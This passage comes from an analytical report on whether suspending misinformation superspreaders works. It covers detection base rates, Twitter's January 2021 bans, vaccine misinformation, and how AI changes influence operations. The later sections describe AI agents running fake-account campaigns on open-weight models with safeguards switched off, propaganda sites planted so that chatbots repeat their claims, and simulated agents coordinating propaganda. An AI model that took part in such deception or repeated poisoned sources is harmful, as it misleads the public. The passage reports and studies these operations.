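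In the collection of jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered, 171 accounts shared more than once, posting about 692 prompts between them. Suspending each account right after its first prompt would have prevented about 521 prompts, or 37% of the collection, but this would have required catching every account by its first prompt.

### False accusations

Supersharers made up about 0.3% of the voter panel. When the target group is that small, even a very accurate detector can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones. The share of accusations that are correct is

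p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of accounts that are targets, s is the share of targets that the detector catches, and f is the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags.

Consider a hypothetical platform with a million users, 3,000 of whom are targets, and a detector that correctly classifies 99% of targets and 99% of other users. It would catch 2,970 targets and miss 30. It would also wrongly flag 9,970 of the other 997,000 users, so only 23% of the flagged accounts would be targets.

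For nine out of ten accusations to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one innocent account in 3,000. A second check, also 99% accurate, would reduce the false accusations to about 100 while still flagging 2,940 of the targets. But this works only if the two checks make unrelated errors. If both tend to flag enthusiastic human posters as automated, the second check would remove few of the false accusations.

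Ranking accounts by the number of their past posts avoids much of this problem, because the platform can see the posts. Errors come mainly from deciding what counts as misinformation. The danger is greater when a platform infers something it cannot see, such as whether an account is automated.

Bot detection shows how inaccurate it can be to identify spreaders in advance. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked by hand a set of supersharers who all had Botometer scores of at least 0.7 out of 1. If those scores were probabilities, at least 70% of the accounts should have been bots, but only about 7% looked automated (margin of error 2% to 12%).

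This casts some doubt on earlier claims that bots dominate the spread of misinformation. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) used Botometer to label 33% of the most active spreaders as bots, compared with 6% of all accounts that had shared a low-credibility article. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the voter panel contained only accounts that matched a real person's name and location, which would have excluded many bots.

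Kramer and colleagues argue that platforms can permanently suspend bots without unintended side effects, since bots have no right to free expression. That is true only if the accounts are bots. The researchers labelled 918 of their 7,043 accounts as bots, using a newer version of Botometer with a cut-off of just 0.4. If the newer version makes similar mistakes, many of those accounts belong to people.

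Suspending a correctly identified superspreader also removes its harmless posts. Only 7% of the links posted by the typical account that DeVerna and colleagues identified by h-index led to low-credibility sites, compared with 3% for accounts identified by total reshares. Selecting accounts by h-index would therefore remove fewer other links for each low-credibility one, though over 90% of the links lost would still lead elsewhere. These figures cover only accounts that were still active when the researchers collected their full posting history, and suspended accounts may have posted a higher proportion of low-credibility links.

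### Uneven political effects

In the United States, removing the main spreaders would affect far more conservatives than liberals. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 38% of supersharers were registered Republicans, compared with 14% of the panel, which made Republicans nearly four times as likely as other panel members to be supersharers. DeVerna and colleagues classified 49 of the 54 political accounts among their active superspreaders as conservative. Kramer and colleagues found a smaller difference among their seven superspreaders, of whom four (57%) leaned right and two (29%) leaned left.

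Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* that even an unbiased policy would lead to uneven suspensions if one side shares more misinformation. Critics have taken uneven suspensions as evidence that platforms are biased. The study covered 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, the Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as the Biden supporters, but they had also shared many more links to untrustworthy sites.

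The difference remained when panels made up only of Republicans rated the sites' trustworthiness, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect left-leaning raters.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, also tested the objection, using Community Notes. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received a note rated helpful. Republicans' posts drew 60% of proposed notes and 70% of those rated helpful. A helpful rating needs approval from people who usually disagree, so the imbalance should have shrunk among helpful notes if left-leaning volunteers had merely been targeting Republicans. Republicans did not post more overall, either, as Democrats wrote more of the tweets in a random sample.

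The exact ratio is uncertain because Renault and colleagues had to infer each author's politics, mainly from the accounts the author followed. The ratio fell to 1.7 when they used only one of their methods. But the direction is consistent across the studies, and biased fact-checkers alone can't easily explain it.

This evidence shows that a neutral rule could produce uneven suspensions, but not that any platform applied its rules neutrally. DeVerna and colleagues found signs of a different kind of favouritism, towards prominent users. About 20% of the superspreaders they identified had verified accounts, compared with only 3% of those who were suspended. They suggest that platforms may avoid suspending prominent people for fear of bad publicity and political pressure. Superspreaders with more followers also tended to account for more of the later retweets, so a platform that spares its most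 prominent users would lose much of the expected benefit of removing top-ranked accounts.

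## What happened when platforms removed the main spreaders?

Misinformation on Twitter fell after the platform removed about 70,000 accounts in January 2021, but researchers cannot say how much of the fall the removals caused, because so much else happened that month. When Twitter and Facebook acted against vaccine misinformation, other accounts seem to have filled much of the gap. Nearly all of this evidence predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it mostly concerns posts that people wrote themselves or spread with simple bots.

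### Twitter after the Capitol riot

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was confirming Joe Biden's election victory. Twitter banned Trump two days later and removed about 70,000 other accounts. Its targets included influential promoters of QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump is fighting a secret ring of child abusers.

In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of the bans on a panel of more than 500,000 active users whose names matched American voter records. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Twitter removed 1,361 of 599,686 panel members, or about 0.23%, between 8 and 12 January. Those users had posted 24% of the panel's links to misinformation sites.

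*Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a sharp drop after the removals in the daily percentage of tweets and retweets that contained misinformation links. Part of this drop was inevitable because the removed accounts could no longer post.

To find out whether anyone else had changed their behaviour, McCabe and colleagues looked at the roughly 26% of remaining panel members who had followed at least one removed account. These followers had shared more misinformation than other users even before the removals, so the two groups have to be compared by how much each changed. Suppose followers went from ten links a month to six, while other users went from two to one. If both groups would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, the removals account for three of the four links the followers lost, and whatever affected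 everybody accounts for the other one.

Followers of the removed accounts shared less misinformation afterwards, at least through retweets. An epidemic model would predict this, because people who mainly retweet have less to pass on when the accounts they follow disappear.

The size of the fall is much less clear. Scimex reports an average reduction of 103 misinformation tweets a day, which looks too small to cover the whole panel. Going by Baribi-Bartov and colleagues' figures, their similar panel posted about 7,000 fake news links a day during the 2020 election. Removing the accounts that posted a quarter of those links would cut well over 1,000 a day, so the figure of 103 probably comes from a narrower comparison.

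### Other explanations for the fall

McCabe and colleagues say they cannot tell how large the effect was, because the removals coincided with the events around 6 January. The riot may have put some people off sharing claims about a stolen election. News about it also filled Twitter, which could have lowered the percentage of posts containing misinformation even if the number had stayed the same.

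The dispute over the election was ending too. Congress confirmed Biden's victory early on 7 January, after which claims of fraud had little chance of changing the result. Miller and Hendrix note that misinformation declined immediately after Trump's victory in 2016, but stayed fairly high after the 2020 vote until 6 January. The confirmation by Congress, rather than the end of voting, might therefore have brought it down.

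Trump's own ban makes the result especially hard to use as evidence about targeting, because Twitter removed his account and the other 70,000 at once. His tweets gave other people a great deal to share and argue about, so losing that one account might have caused most of the fall. In that case, Twitter might have achieved nearly as much without removing the others. But the data are also consistent with his ban having had little effect, which would strengthen the case for removing large numbers of less famous accounts.

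Many heavy sharers also left without being banned. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a university's summary of the research, reports that the number of heaviest misinformation sharers in the panel, initially about 600, fell by more than half. The number of QAnon sharers fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. Some people may have left because Twitter had banned their friends or favourite accounts, in which case the bans contributed to these departures too. But people who left by choice could continue sharing misinformation elsewhere.

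Comparing followers with other users doesn't fully solve these problems. People who followed the removed accounts were probably more likely to support Trump, so the riot and the end of the dispute may have affected them more. Researchers making this comparison would then credit the removals with changes that would have happened anyway.

### Most supersharers kept their accounts

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked on the 2,107 supersharers from the 2020 election in December 2021. Twitter had suspended 23% of them, and 62.6% were still posting. Of the suspensions, 85% came in January 2021, two months after the vote and the same month as the Capitol riot. Twitter had suspended only about 70 supersharers at any other time.

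Twitter suspended supersharers far more often than other people. Among the comparison groups, it had suspended 7.1% of those who shared fake news less heavily, 3.6% of the heaviest sharers of reliable political news, and 0.1% of ordinary panel members. But it acted too late to affect what voters saw before the election. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, also report that Twitter rarely removed repeat offenders during the election, though some had hundreds of thousands or millions of followers.

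Twitter's choice of accounts also helps explain why the real removals could not match the simulated ones. Twitter removed accounts for what it saw as the worst violations of its rules, not for posting the most links. In the simulation by Baribi-Bartov and colleagues, suspending 0.25% of the panel removed 67% of later fake news links. In January 2021, Twitter removed almost the same percentage of McCabe and colleagues' panel, but those people had posted only 24% of the misinformation.

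So the January removals are a poor test of whether suspending the top-ranked accounts would cut sharing by two thirds. They reveal more about how the remaining users respond. In a simulation, those users carry on as before, but the followers in the real panel shared less. If the removals caused even part of that drop, the simulation would underestimate the short-term benefit. But the study followed the panel only until February 2021, and evidence over a longer period is less encouraging.

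### The Disinformation Dozen

In March 2021, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that 12 people accounted for up to 65% of the anti-vaccine content in a sample from Facebook and Twitter. It called them the "Disinformation Dozen" and urged platforms to ban them.

That August, Facebook objected that the analysis covered only 483 pieces of content from 30 Facebook groups. It said the 12 people accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on Facebook, and that it had removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to them.

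The two percentages do not contradict each other, because the 65% is a share of anti-vaccine posts in a sample, while the other is a share of views of all vaccine content, including news reports and official advice. If anti-vaccine posts received 1% of those views, the 12 people would account for 5% of anti-vaccine views, which would be far less than 65% but still a lot for 12 people. Neither figure measures how many others began sharing anti-vaccine posts because of them.

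In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) followed a group of accounts that included half of the Dozen. They collected more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022 and sorted the accounts discussing vaccines into 25 communities, based on who retweeted whom. One community consisted of prominent American vaccine sceptics.

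Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020. In March 2021 it introduced a "five strikes" rule, under which it warned repeat offenders and eventually removed their accounts. The researchers forecast what would have happened if earlier trends had continued, then compared the forecasts with the actual tweets and with changes in pro-vaccine communities.

Vaccine-sceptical communities' combined share of vaccine tweets rose from about 25% before the policy to about 60% by the end of 2022. The odds that a vaccine tweet came from the prominent sceptics' community were 67% below the forecast in the first phase and 22% below it under the five-strikes rule. But under that rule, all the other sceptical communities produced a larger share of vaccine tweets than forecast. Tweets from sceptical communities as a whole also drew more retweets, rising from about one per 500 followers to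 one per 200.

These data show a similar pattern after the January 2021 removals. The odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community that included Trump's account immediately fell to 86% below the forecast. Under the five-strikes rule, however, the odds were 3.6 times the forecast for a community of right-wing influencers and 2.7 times the forecast for one of right-wing commentators.

Broniatowski and colleagues think Twitter's design is partly responsible. Any user can retweet any other, and the sceptical communities were already retweeting each other heavily, so people could easily find similar posts when an account disappeared.

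A rising share of tweets doesn't necessarily mean more tweets, though. Many people may have stopped tweeting about vaccines once they had been vaccinated, while vaccine mandates gave sceptics more to complain about. The sceptics' share would then have grown even if Twitter had held down their numbers. Broniatowski and colleagues consider it implausible that an outside event explains the results, because it would have had to affect only one side, at the right moment, for a long time. A gradual loss of interest seems easier to believe, but it would not explain why each sceptical tweet received more retweets. The researchers claim only that the results are what one would expect from an ineffective policy, not that the policy caused the growth.

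These findings are compatible with those of McCabe and colleagues, who counted links on all topics over a few weeks. Removing accounts may cut misinformation at first without preventing related accounts from growing over the next two years.

Facebook's vaccine policy was little more effective. In a 2023 study, Broniatowski and several of the same researchers found that engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall overall after Facebook began removing it. Broniatowski and colleagues now acknowledge that the study could not separate the effect of deleting posts from that of banning accounts, because Facebook started doing both at about the same time.

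### Where the audiences went

Banned leaders can return through other people. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of the research, describes "minion accounts", which appear after a ban and are clearly linked to the banned person.

In each of six operations against hate organisations, Facebook removed several hundred core members at once so that nobody would be left to help the others regroup. For *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) followed 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the removed members' posts. The researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, so they could see what people viewed as well as what they posted.

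Before the removals, these people saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts or comments a day. Afterwards they saw about 10% fewer, a drop of nearly 0.5 a day. They also saw less hateful content from sources other than the removed members, so they did not simply find a replacement on Facebook. They produced slightly less hateful content themselves, but they also posted less overall, and the hateful proportion of their comments did not change.

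The average does not show an early backlash among people who had seen the most posts from an organisation. At first, they viewed and produced more hateful content and engaged more with each other. This lasted less than two months, after which their engagement with hateful content fell too. People who had seen little of the organisation cut back on hateful content from the start. This is a fairly good result for a platform that mainly wants to protect people on the edge of such a group.

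The study is more convincing about cause and effect than the research on the Capitol riot. The six removals happened on different dates, depending on when investigators finished gathering evidence, so Thomas and Wahedi could compare audiences whose organisation had been removed with audiences whose organisation was still there. However, hate organisations have leaders and members, whereas most supersharers seem to be separate individuals, so removing several hundred of them would not break up an organisation.

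A fall on one platform may also mean a rise elsewhere. *Cross-Platform Reactions* (2023) raises the concern that bans drive away casual followers but bring the most committed ones together on less strict sites. However, *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that attention to banned influencers also fell outside the platform that issued the ban.

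Attention to those influencers jumped in the month before the ban, probably because of whatever had provoked the ban. Comparing that month with the months afterwards would have exaggerated the ban's effect, since most scandals fade anyway. The researchers instead used attention three months before the ban as their baseline.

Migration to other sites was almost complete when a whole site, Parler, went down. Parler, a social network popular with the far right, had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, and it stayed offline until 25 February. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites, using data from people who had agreed to let a company track their browsing.

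| Change in the chance of visiting on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |

The chance of visiting any fringe site, including Parler, did not change significantly. Sites such as Gab and Rumble replaced Parler within weeks. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that banning individual accounts may work differently. Parler's users had no choice about leaving, but a banned influencer's followers have to choose to leave a platform where they still have friends and other accounts to follow.

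Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, found few signs that ordinary Twitter users moved to other platforms after the January removals. They followed people who had taken part in a survey during the 2020 election. Only 16 of them had posted links to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the removals, and 23 did so afterwards. But people can use another site without linking to it on Twitter. Of the 1,778 accounts in the study, 443 were no longer active by April 2022, and the researchers could not tell where those people went. Conservatives were more likely to be among them.

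Buntain and Snegovaya also tracked the political leaning of the news sites that people linked to. After the removals, Twitter users linked to more partisan sites, a shift about as large as the gap between the Washington Post and the more left-wing HuffPost. Within a few weeks they had returned to their starting point, and they kept moving towards the centre. Reddit users with similar earlier habits moved towards the centre immediately and showed no later trend, which suggests that the changes on Twitter were not just a response to the news. These results don't show whether users shared less false information, because partisan articles can be accurate.

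### Did the threat of removal deter others?

Suspensions might also deter people who have not been suspended. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, looked for this effect in tweets from 2011 to 2021 that endorsed false claims about cancer. They started with 81 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, such as one that marijuana cures cancer, and found 96,836 accounts that had supported at least one.

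Twitter announced a policy of removing malicious accounts in February 2017. In the years that followed, the average monthly number of bots spreading the claims was 84% lower, and their activity was 98% lower. The number of human users spreading the claims did not change significantly, nor did the amount they posted.

The estimates for humans are too imprecise to show whether the policy deterred people. Based on the reported margin of error, the number of people spreading the claims could have halved or risen almost sixfold. The figures for bots do not show whether Twitter deterred bot operators or just deleted their bots.

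The division into bots and humans is also doubtful. Karami and colleagues used Botometer, which classified as bots nearly half of the accounts it could score. The same tool had given high bot scores to many supersharers who did not look automated. About a third of the accounts in the cancer study had no score, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. The study therefore provides the least information about the accounts that the policy affected most directly.

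### When banned accounts came back

Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022 and soon restored many suspended accounts, including Trump's. There is little evidence of how this affected misinformation. Broniatowski and colleagues found that the community including Trump's account then produced a larger share of vaccine tweets, with odds 85% above the forecast. This partly reversed the fall that had followed the ban.

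Trump did not tweet again until August 2023, so the increase must have come from other accounts in the community. Some of them may also have just returned, and others may have felt freer to post. Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on COVID-19 misinformation on 23 November 2022, days after restoring Trump's account, so the study cannot show which change caused the increase. It also cannot show whether the increase lasted, because the data end in mid-December.

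## Does AI change who the spreaders are and how fast they are replaced?

AI has made fake accounts and their posts much cheaper to replace, but it has done less to help those accounts gain an audience. The two influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) that OpenAI rated as spreading furthest in 2026 did so mainly through news outlets that people already read. Several networks of fake accounts reached almost nobody.

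### Accounts and operators

A ranking of accounts treats each one as a separate spreader. That was reasonable in Baribi-Bartov and colleagues' study, which matched every account to a real voter. It is inaccurate when one person or organisation runs many accounts.

Suppose 1,000 accounts each post three false stories a month. Sharing looks even, and suspending any ten would remove 1% of the stories. But if one operator runs all 1,000, that operator is responsible for every story. Ranking accounts by how much they post would not find this superspreader, because none of its accounts stands out.

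This could partly explain why AI-generated posts come from so many accounts. It is less likely to explain the misleading AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues collected, because the accounts that posted them had large followings on average, and few operators would treat such accounts as disposable.

An operator can also make its posts look more contagious than they are. In 2020, Twitter disclosed an operation linked to China in which about 150,000 accounts amplified the posts of 23,750 core accounts (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*). An estimate of R would include each of those 150,000 accounts as a new sharer, even if no outsider had shared anything.

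That network predates ChatGPT, and so does another network of about 200,000 accounts that Twitter suspended in 2019. Operators could evidently get accounts in bulk without generative AI, but they needed people to run them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own, could do much of that work.

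### When removed accounts come back

A simple model shows why the speed of replacement matters. Suppose an account runs for L days before a platform removes it, and its operator takes d days to put another in its place. In every cycle of d + L days, the account is missing for d days, so removal suppresses

share of activity suppressed = d/(d + L)

If the platform takes 30 days to remove an account and the operator takes 30 days to replace it, removal suppresses half of the activity. If the operator needs only one day, removal suppresses 1/31, or about 3%.

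| Life of the account before removal | 30 days to replace | 7 days to replace | 1 day to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 7 days | 81% | 50% | 13% |
| 1 day | 97% | 88% | 50% |

Only the ratio of d to L matters. If AI cuts the replacement time from 30 days to one, the platform has to find accounts within one day instead of 30 to keep suppressing half of their activity.

The model assumes that the operator runs a fixed number of accounts, but an operator that loses half its activity to removals can compensate by running twice as many. It can also keep spare accounts ready, which brings d close to zero. Zhang quotes a January 2026 reply on X in which Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts. That figure may be a rough guess. Bier said the operators registered these accounts before X restricted sign-ups,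 so each removal should permanently shrink the pool as long as the restrictions hold.

The model also assumes that a replacement is as good as the original. A new account can post straight away, but it usually starts without followers. Suppose its following grows steadily from zero and would take b days to reach the size of the old one. If the platform removes the account before then, its average audience while it is running is L/(2b) of the full audience, so

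share of reach suppressed = 1 − [L/(d + L)] × [L/(2b)]

With L = 30, d = 1 and b = 300, removal cuts the operator's reach by 95% but its posts by only 3%. If AI also helped the operator rebuild its following in 30 days, the cut in reach would drop to 52%.

So the case for removing accounts depends much more on b than on d. That case is weaker on platforms such as TikTok, where a new account may not need followers to be seen because the platform often recommends posts from accounts a user doesn't follow.

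### Networks that AI agents run

The best evidence that d is falling comes from a September New York Times report, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). In it, US officials and security researchers said that Iran, China and groups in Israel had each used AI agents to run campaigns. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and quickly filled them with false posts. Officials said it was one of the first times that agents had handled every stage of a campaign, though they described the results as crude.

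The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, in most cases with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI can close an operator's ChatGPT accounts, but no company can withdraw a model that the operator has already downloaded.

The Iranian campaign did find an audience. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans, posted political memes during the first half of 2026 and attracted nearly 80,000 followers, according to ChinaTechNews's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which summarizes the New York Times report. Meta put the Instagram following of what seems to be the same network at roughly 79,400, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

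That counts against the idea that AI-run accounts cannot win followers, but it is a small audience for a state campaign. Together, the accounts had less than a seventh as many followers as one average account in Drolsbach and colleagues' data, and some of those followers may have been fake. The operators also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate, but Meta told Axios that none of these attempts succeeded. The accounts may have done as well as they did because they had months to build a following.

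One of the Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that used the Chinese model DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts posting about Israel's coming election. A co-founder called it an experiment to see how people could abuse poorly protected models. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts.

### 200,000 accounts on X

In August 2026, X said it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted on American AI and energy policy, including the building of data centres, but X did not say what the rest were for.

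Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the 200 accounts. He searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. Most were links, several of them to local news about electricity prices, and some carried AI-generated cartoons. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

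Linvill found at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement, and concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts about data centres. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

The search would have missed any accounts that did not use the hashtag, so some of the 200 may have done better. But the result matches the model's prediction for a very short L. Linvill thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers. The operator may have been able to replace them within minutes, but this would have helped little if X also suspended every replacement before it gained followers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another campaign of Chinese origin, about data centres, that also failed to spread beyond its own accounts.

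A Russian operation called Stop News came back after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, but it attracted almost no audience. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), its main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

### More accounts or better ones?

Two Six Technologies, a company that sells tools for tracking influence operations, found no surge in fake accounts on X as AI made them cheaper, which suggests that operators need more than accounts. According to Cyber Security News, the company counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active fake accounts each for Russia and China in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Both countries halved the number of posts while improving their quality, and they reused old accounts for new campaigns instead of having AI agents open new ones.

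Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* attributes this to efforts to avoid detection and stand out from low-quality AI content. Accounts now behave more like people, and operators use AI to add pictures and translate posts. An old account also has a history and perhaps some followers, so operators who reuse one spend less time building an audience.

These counts include only accounts that Two Six's models could identify with high confidence. Accounts that imitate people well are the hardest to identify, so their numbers could have grown without showing up in the counts. The counts also leave out idle accounts, which may be why the totals are so much lower than X's figure of 200,000.

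By contrast, Graphika, another company that investigates influence operations, found that AI had helped campaigns produce content faster and at a larger scale (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025, *Cheap Tricks*). The two findings could both be right if some operators have used AI to post more while Russia and China, at least on X, have used it to improve their posts. A platform that looks only for sudden floods of posts would miss operators who use AI to post better content without posting more of it.

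### Audiences that operators borrow

OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 according to how far they spread, and few score above 2. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, covers two that scored higher. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5, the highest rating it has given, and the Iranian one 4.

AI did little of the work in the Russian operation. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used a fake persona to run the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that these employees produced most of the centre's original content themselves.

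The operators used AI to help make fake leaked documents and audio recordings. One recording falsely suggested that Bolivia's government was about to shut off water to La Paz, which led the government to issue a denial. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that such fakes made up a minority of their work.

The high rating came from a much older kind of trick. By their own account, the operators posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters in response.

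No platform could have stopped this by ranking accounts. The story went by email to a school and then reached two news outlets and a politician, none of whom belonged to the operation. OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' own reports are poor evidence of how much they achieved.

The Iranian operation allows a more direct comparison because one operator used the same AI tools to write batches of social media comments and to pitch long articles to editors through seven fake journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the comments 2 and the articles 4. OpenAI also saw that, across the 30 operations it has exposed, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

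About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One had almost 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Many of those followers may never have seen the articles. Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media.

Linvill told NPR that AI made the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve a few years earlier. So AI can help an operator reach an established audience, even though it cannot easily create one. Operators also borrow reputations more crudely, by claiming ties to real experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a supposed research institute, apparently part of a Russian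 operation, that listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, though none of them had heard of it.

This suggests that anyone trying to stop such an operation could focus on the outlets that publish its articles. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 of them, about a fifth of the total, under four of the fake names. Warning a dozen editors would be far easier than finding every fake commenter.

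Banning the operators from ChatGPT may accomplish less. Their articles appeared over about 15 months. If they needed three months to invent new journalists and win over editors, a ban after every 15 months of activity would stop them for only 3 of every 18 months, or 17% of the time. If editors checked whether unfamiliar contributors exist, the replacement delay d would rise for every operator who invents journalists.

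It is less clear whether these campaigns change anyone's mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says questions remain about whether they influence public opinion. OpenAI's ratings can't be used to settle this, because they measure how far a story travels and who responds to it. The Polish politician, for example, belonged to the far right and may already have held the same view of Bandera's supporters.

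A fake account can also gain an audience when an account with a real following shares its posts. The New York Times identified at least 304 TikTok accounts since January 2026 that used AI-generated people to promote Donald Trump, according to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026). Many have since vanished. Trump reposted content from at least one of them, which had spread false claims about California's governor. In that case, the potential superspreader was Trump rather than the AI-generated account that first posted the content.

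### Finding the group behind the accounts

A platform has very little evidence for judging an account that posts only two or three times, but it has more when it looks at many accounts together. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, estimates whether each post is AI-generated, then combines the results by user, time and topic to look for small campaigns.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts. If 20 people independently post about a topic in the same hour, the chance that it wrongly flags five or more of the 20 posts is less than one in 700,000. A cluster of flagged posts is therefore much stronger evidence than a single flagged post.

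The errors may be correlated, though. A detector that misclassifies slogans as AI writing will flag a whole group of genuine campaigners, and people who use a chatbot to polish their posts will also look like part of a campaign.

To test the method, Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages, hid them among real posts, and recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. The method also showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Nobody knows which of those posts belonged to campaigns, so the election data cannot show how often the method is right.

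AI agents may not need a person to coordinate them. Researchers at the University of Southern California simulated a social network of 50 AI agents and instructed 10 of them to promote an invented candidate and spread a hashtag. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns Without Human Direction* (2026) reports that those 10 could coordinate by themselves, and that the results were consistent when the researchers expanded the network to 500 agents. The ordinary users in the simulation were also AI agents, so it provides little evidence about whether people would join in.

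Ten accounts pushing one hashtag are easier to spot as a group than one at a time, but Elmas and colleagues found that real activists behave the same way. A platform can also check information that outside researchers rarely see, such as whether accounts share a device or phone number. Without such evidence, suspending a whole group risks silencing many real people.

### Chatbots that repeat false claims

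A chatbot can spread a false claim without any fake accounts. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five AI models for false claims that came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, about one answer in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims. Another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% directly refuted them.

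In one example, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power plants. It cited an article by the foundation.

These percentages describe answers Demos chose to test, not chatbots' error rate in everyday use. They also cannot show whether the problem is getting better. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading AI tools repeated claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time, but they tested different claims from Demos.

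A chatbot reaches a great many users, but it is unknown how many of those who believe its false answers pass them on. Correcting the model is a targeted measure because it acts on a single spreader, yet it protects everyone who asks. If a chatbot received 100,000 questions a month about false claims and supported the claims in one answer out of six, it would give about 17,000 misleading answers. Halving that rate would prevent more than 8,000 a month without suspending any users.

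The developer can also repeat the same questions after changing the model to see whether the answers have improved. Platforms have no equally simple way to find out what a suspension achieved.

But corrections may not last if the chatbot searches the web. Demos warns that propagandists place false material on sites that look trustworthy so that chatbots will use it as a source. If the developer blocks one site, the propagandists can open another and fill it with AI-written articles. The replacement model then applies to websites instead of accounts. Training the chatbot to judge sources better would help against sites that don't exist yet, but could also make it distrust small, honest publications that few others cite.

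## How do measures that reach every user compare?

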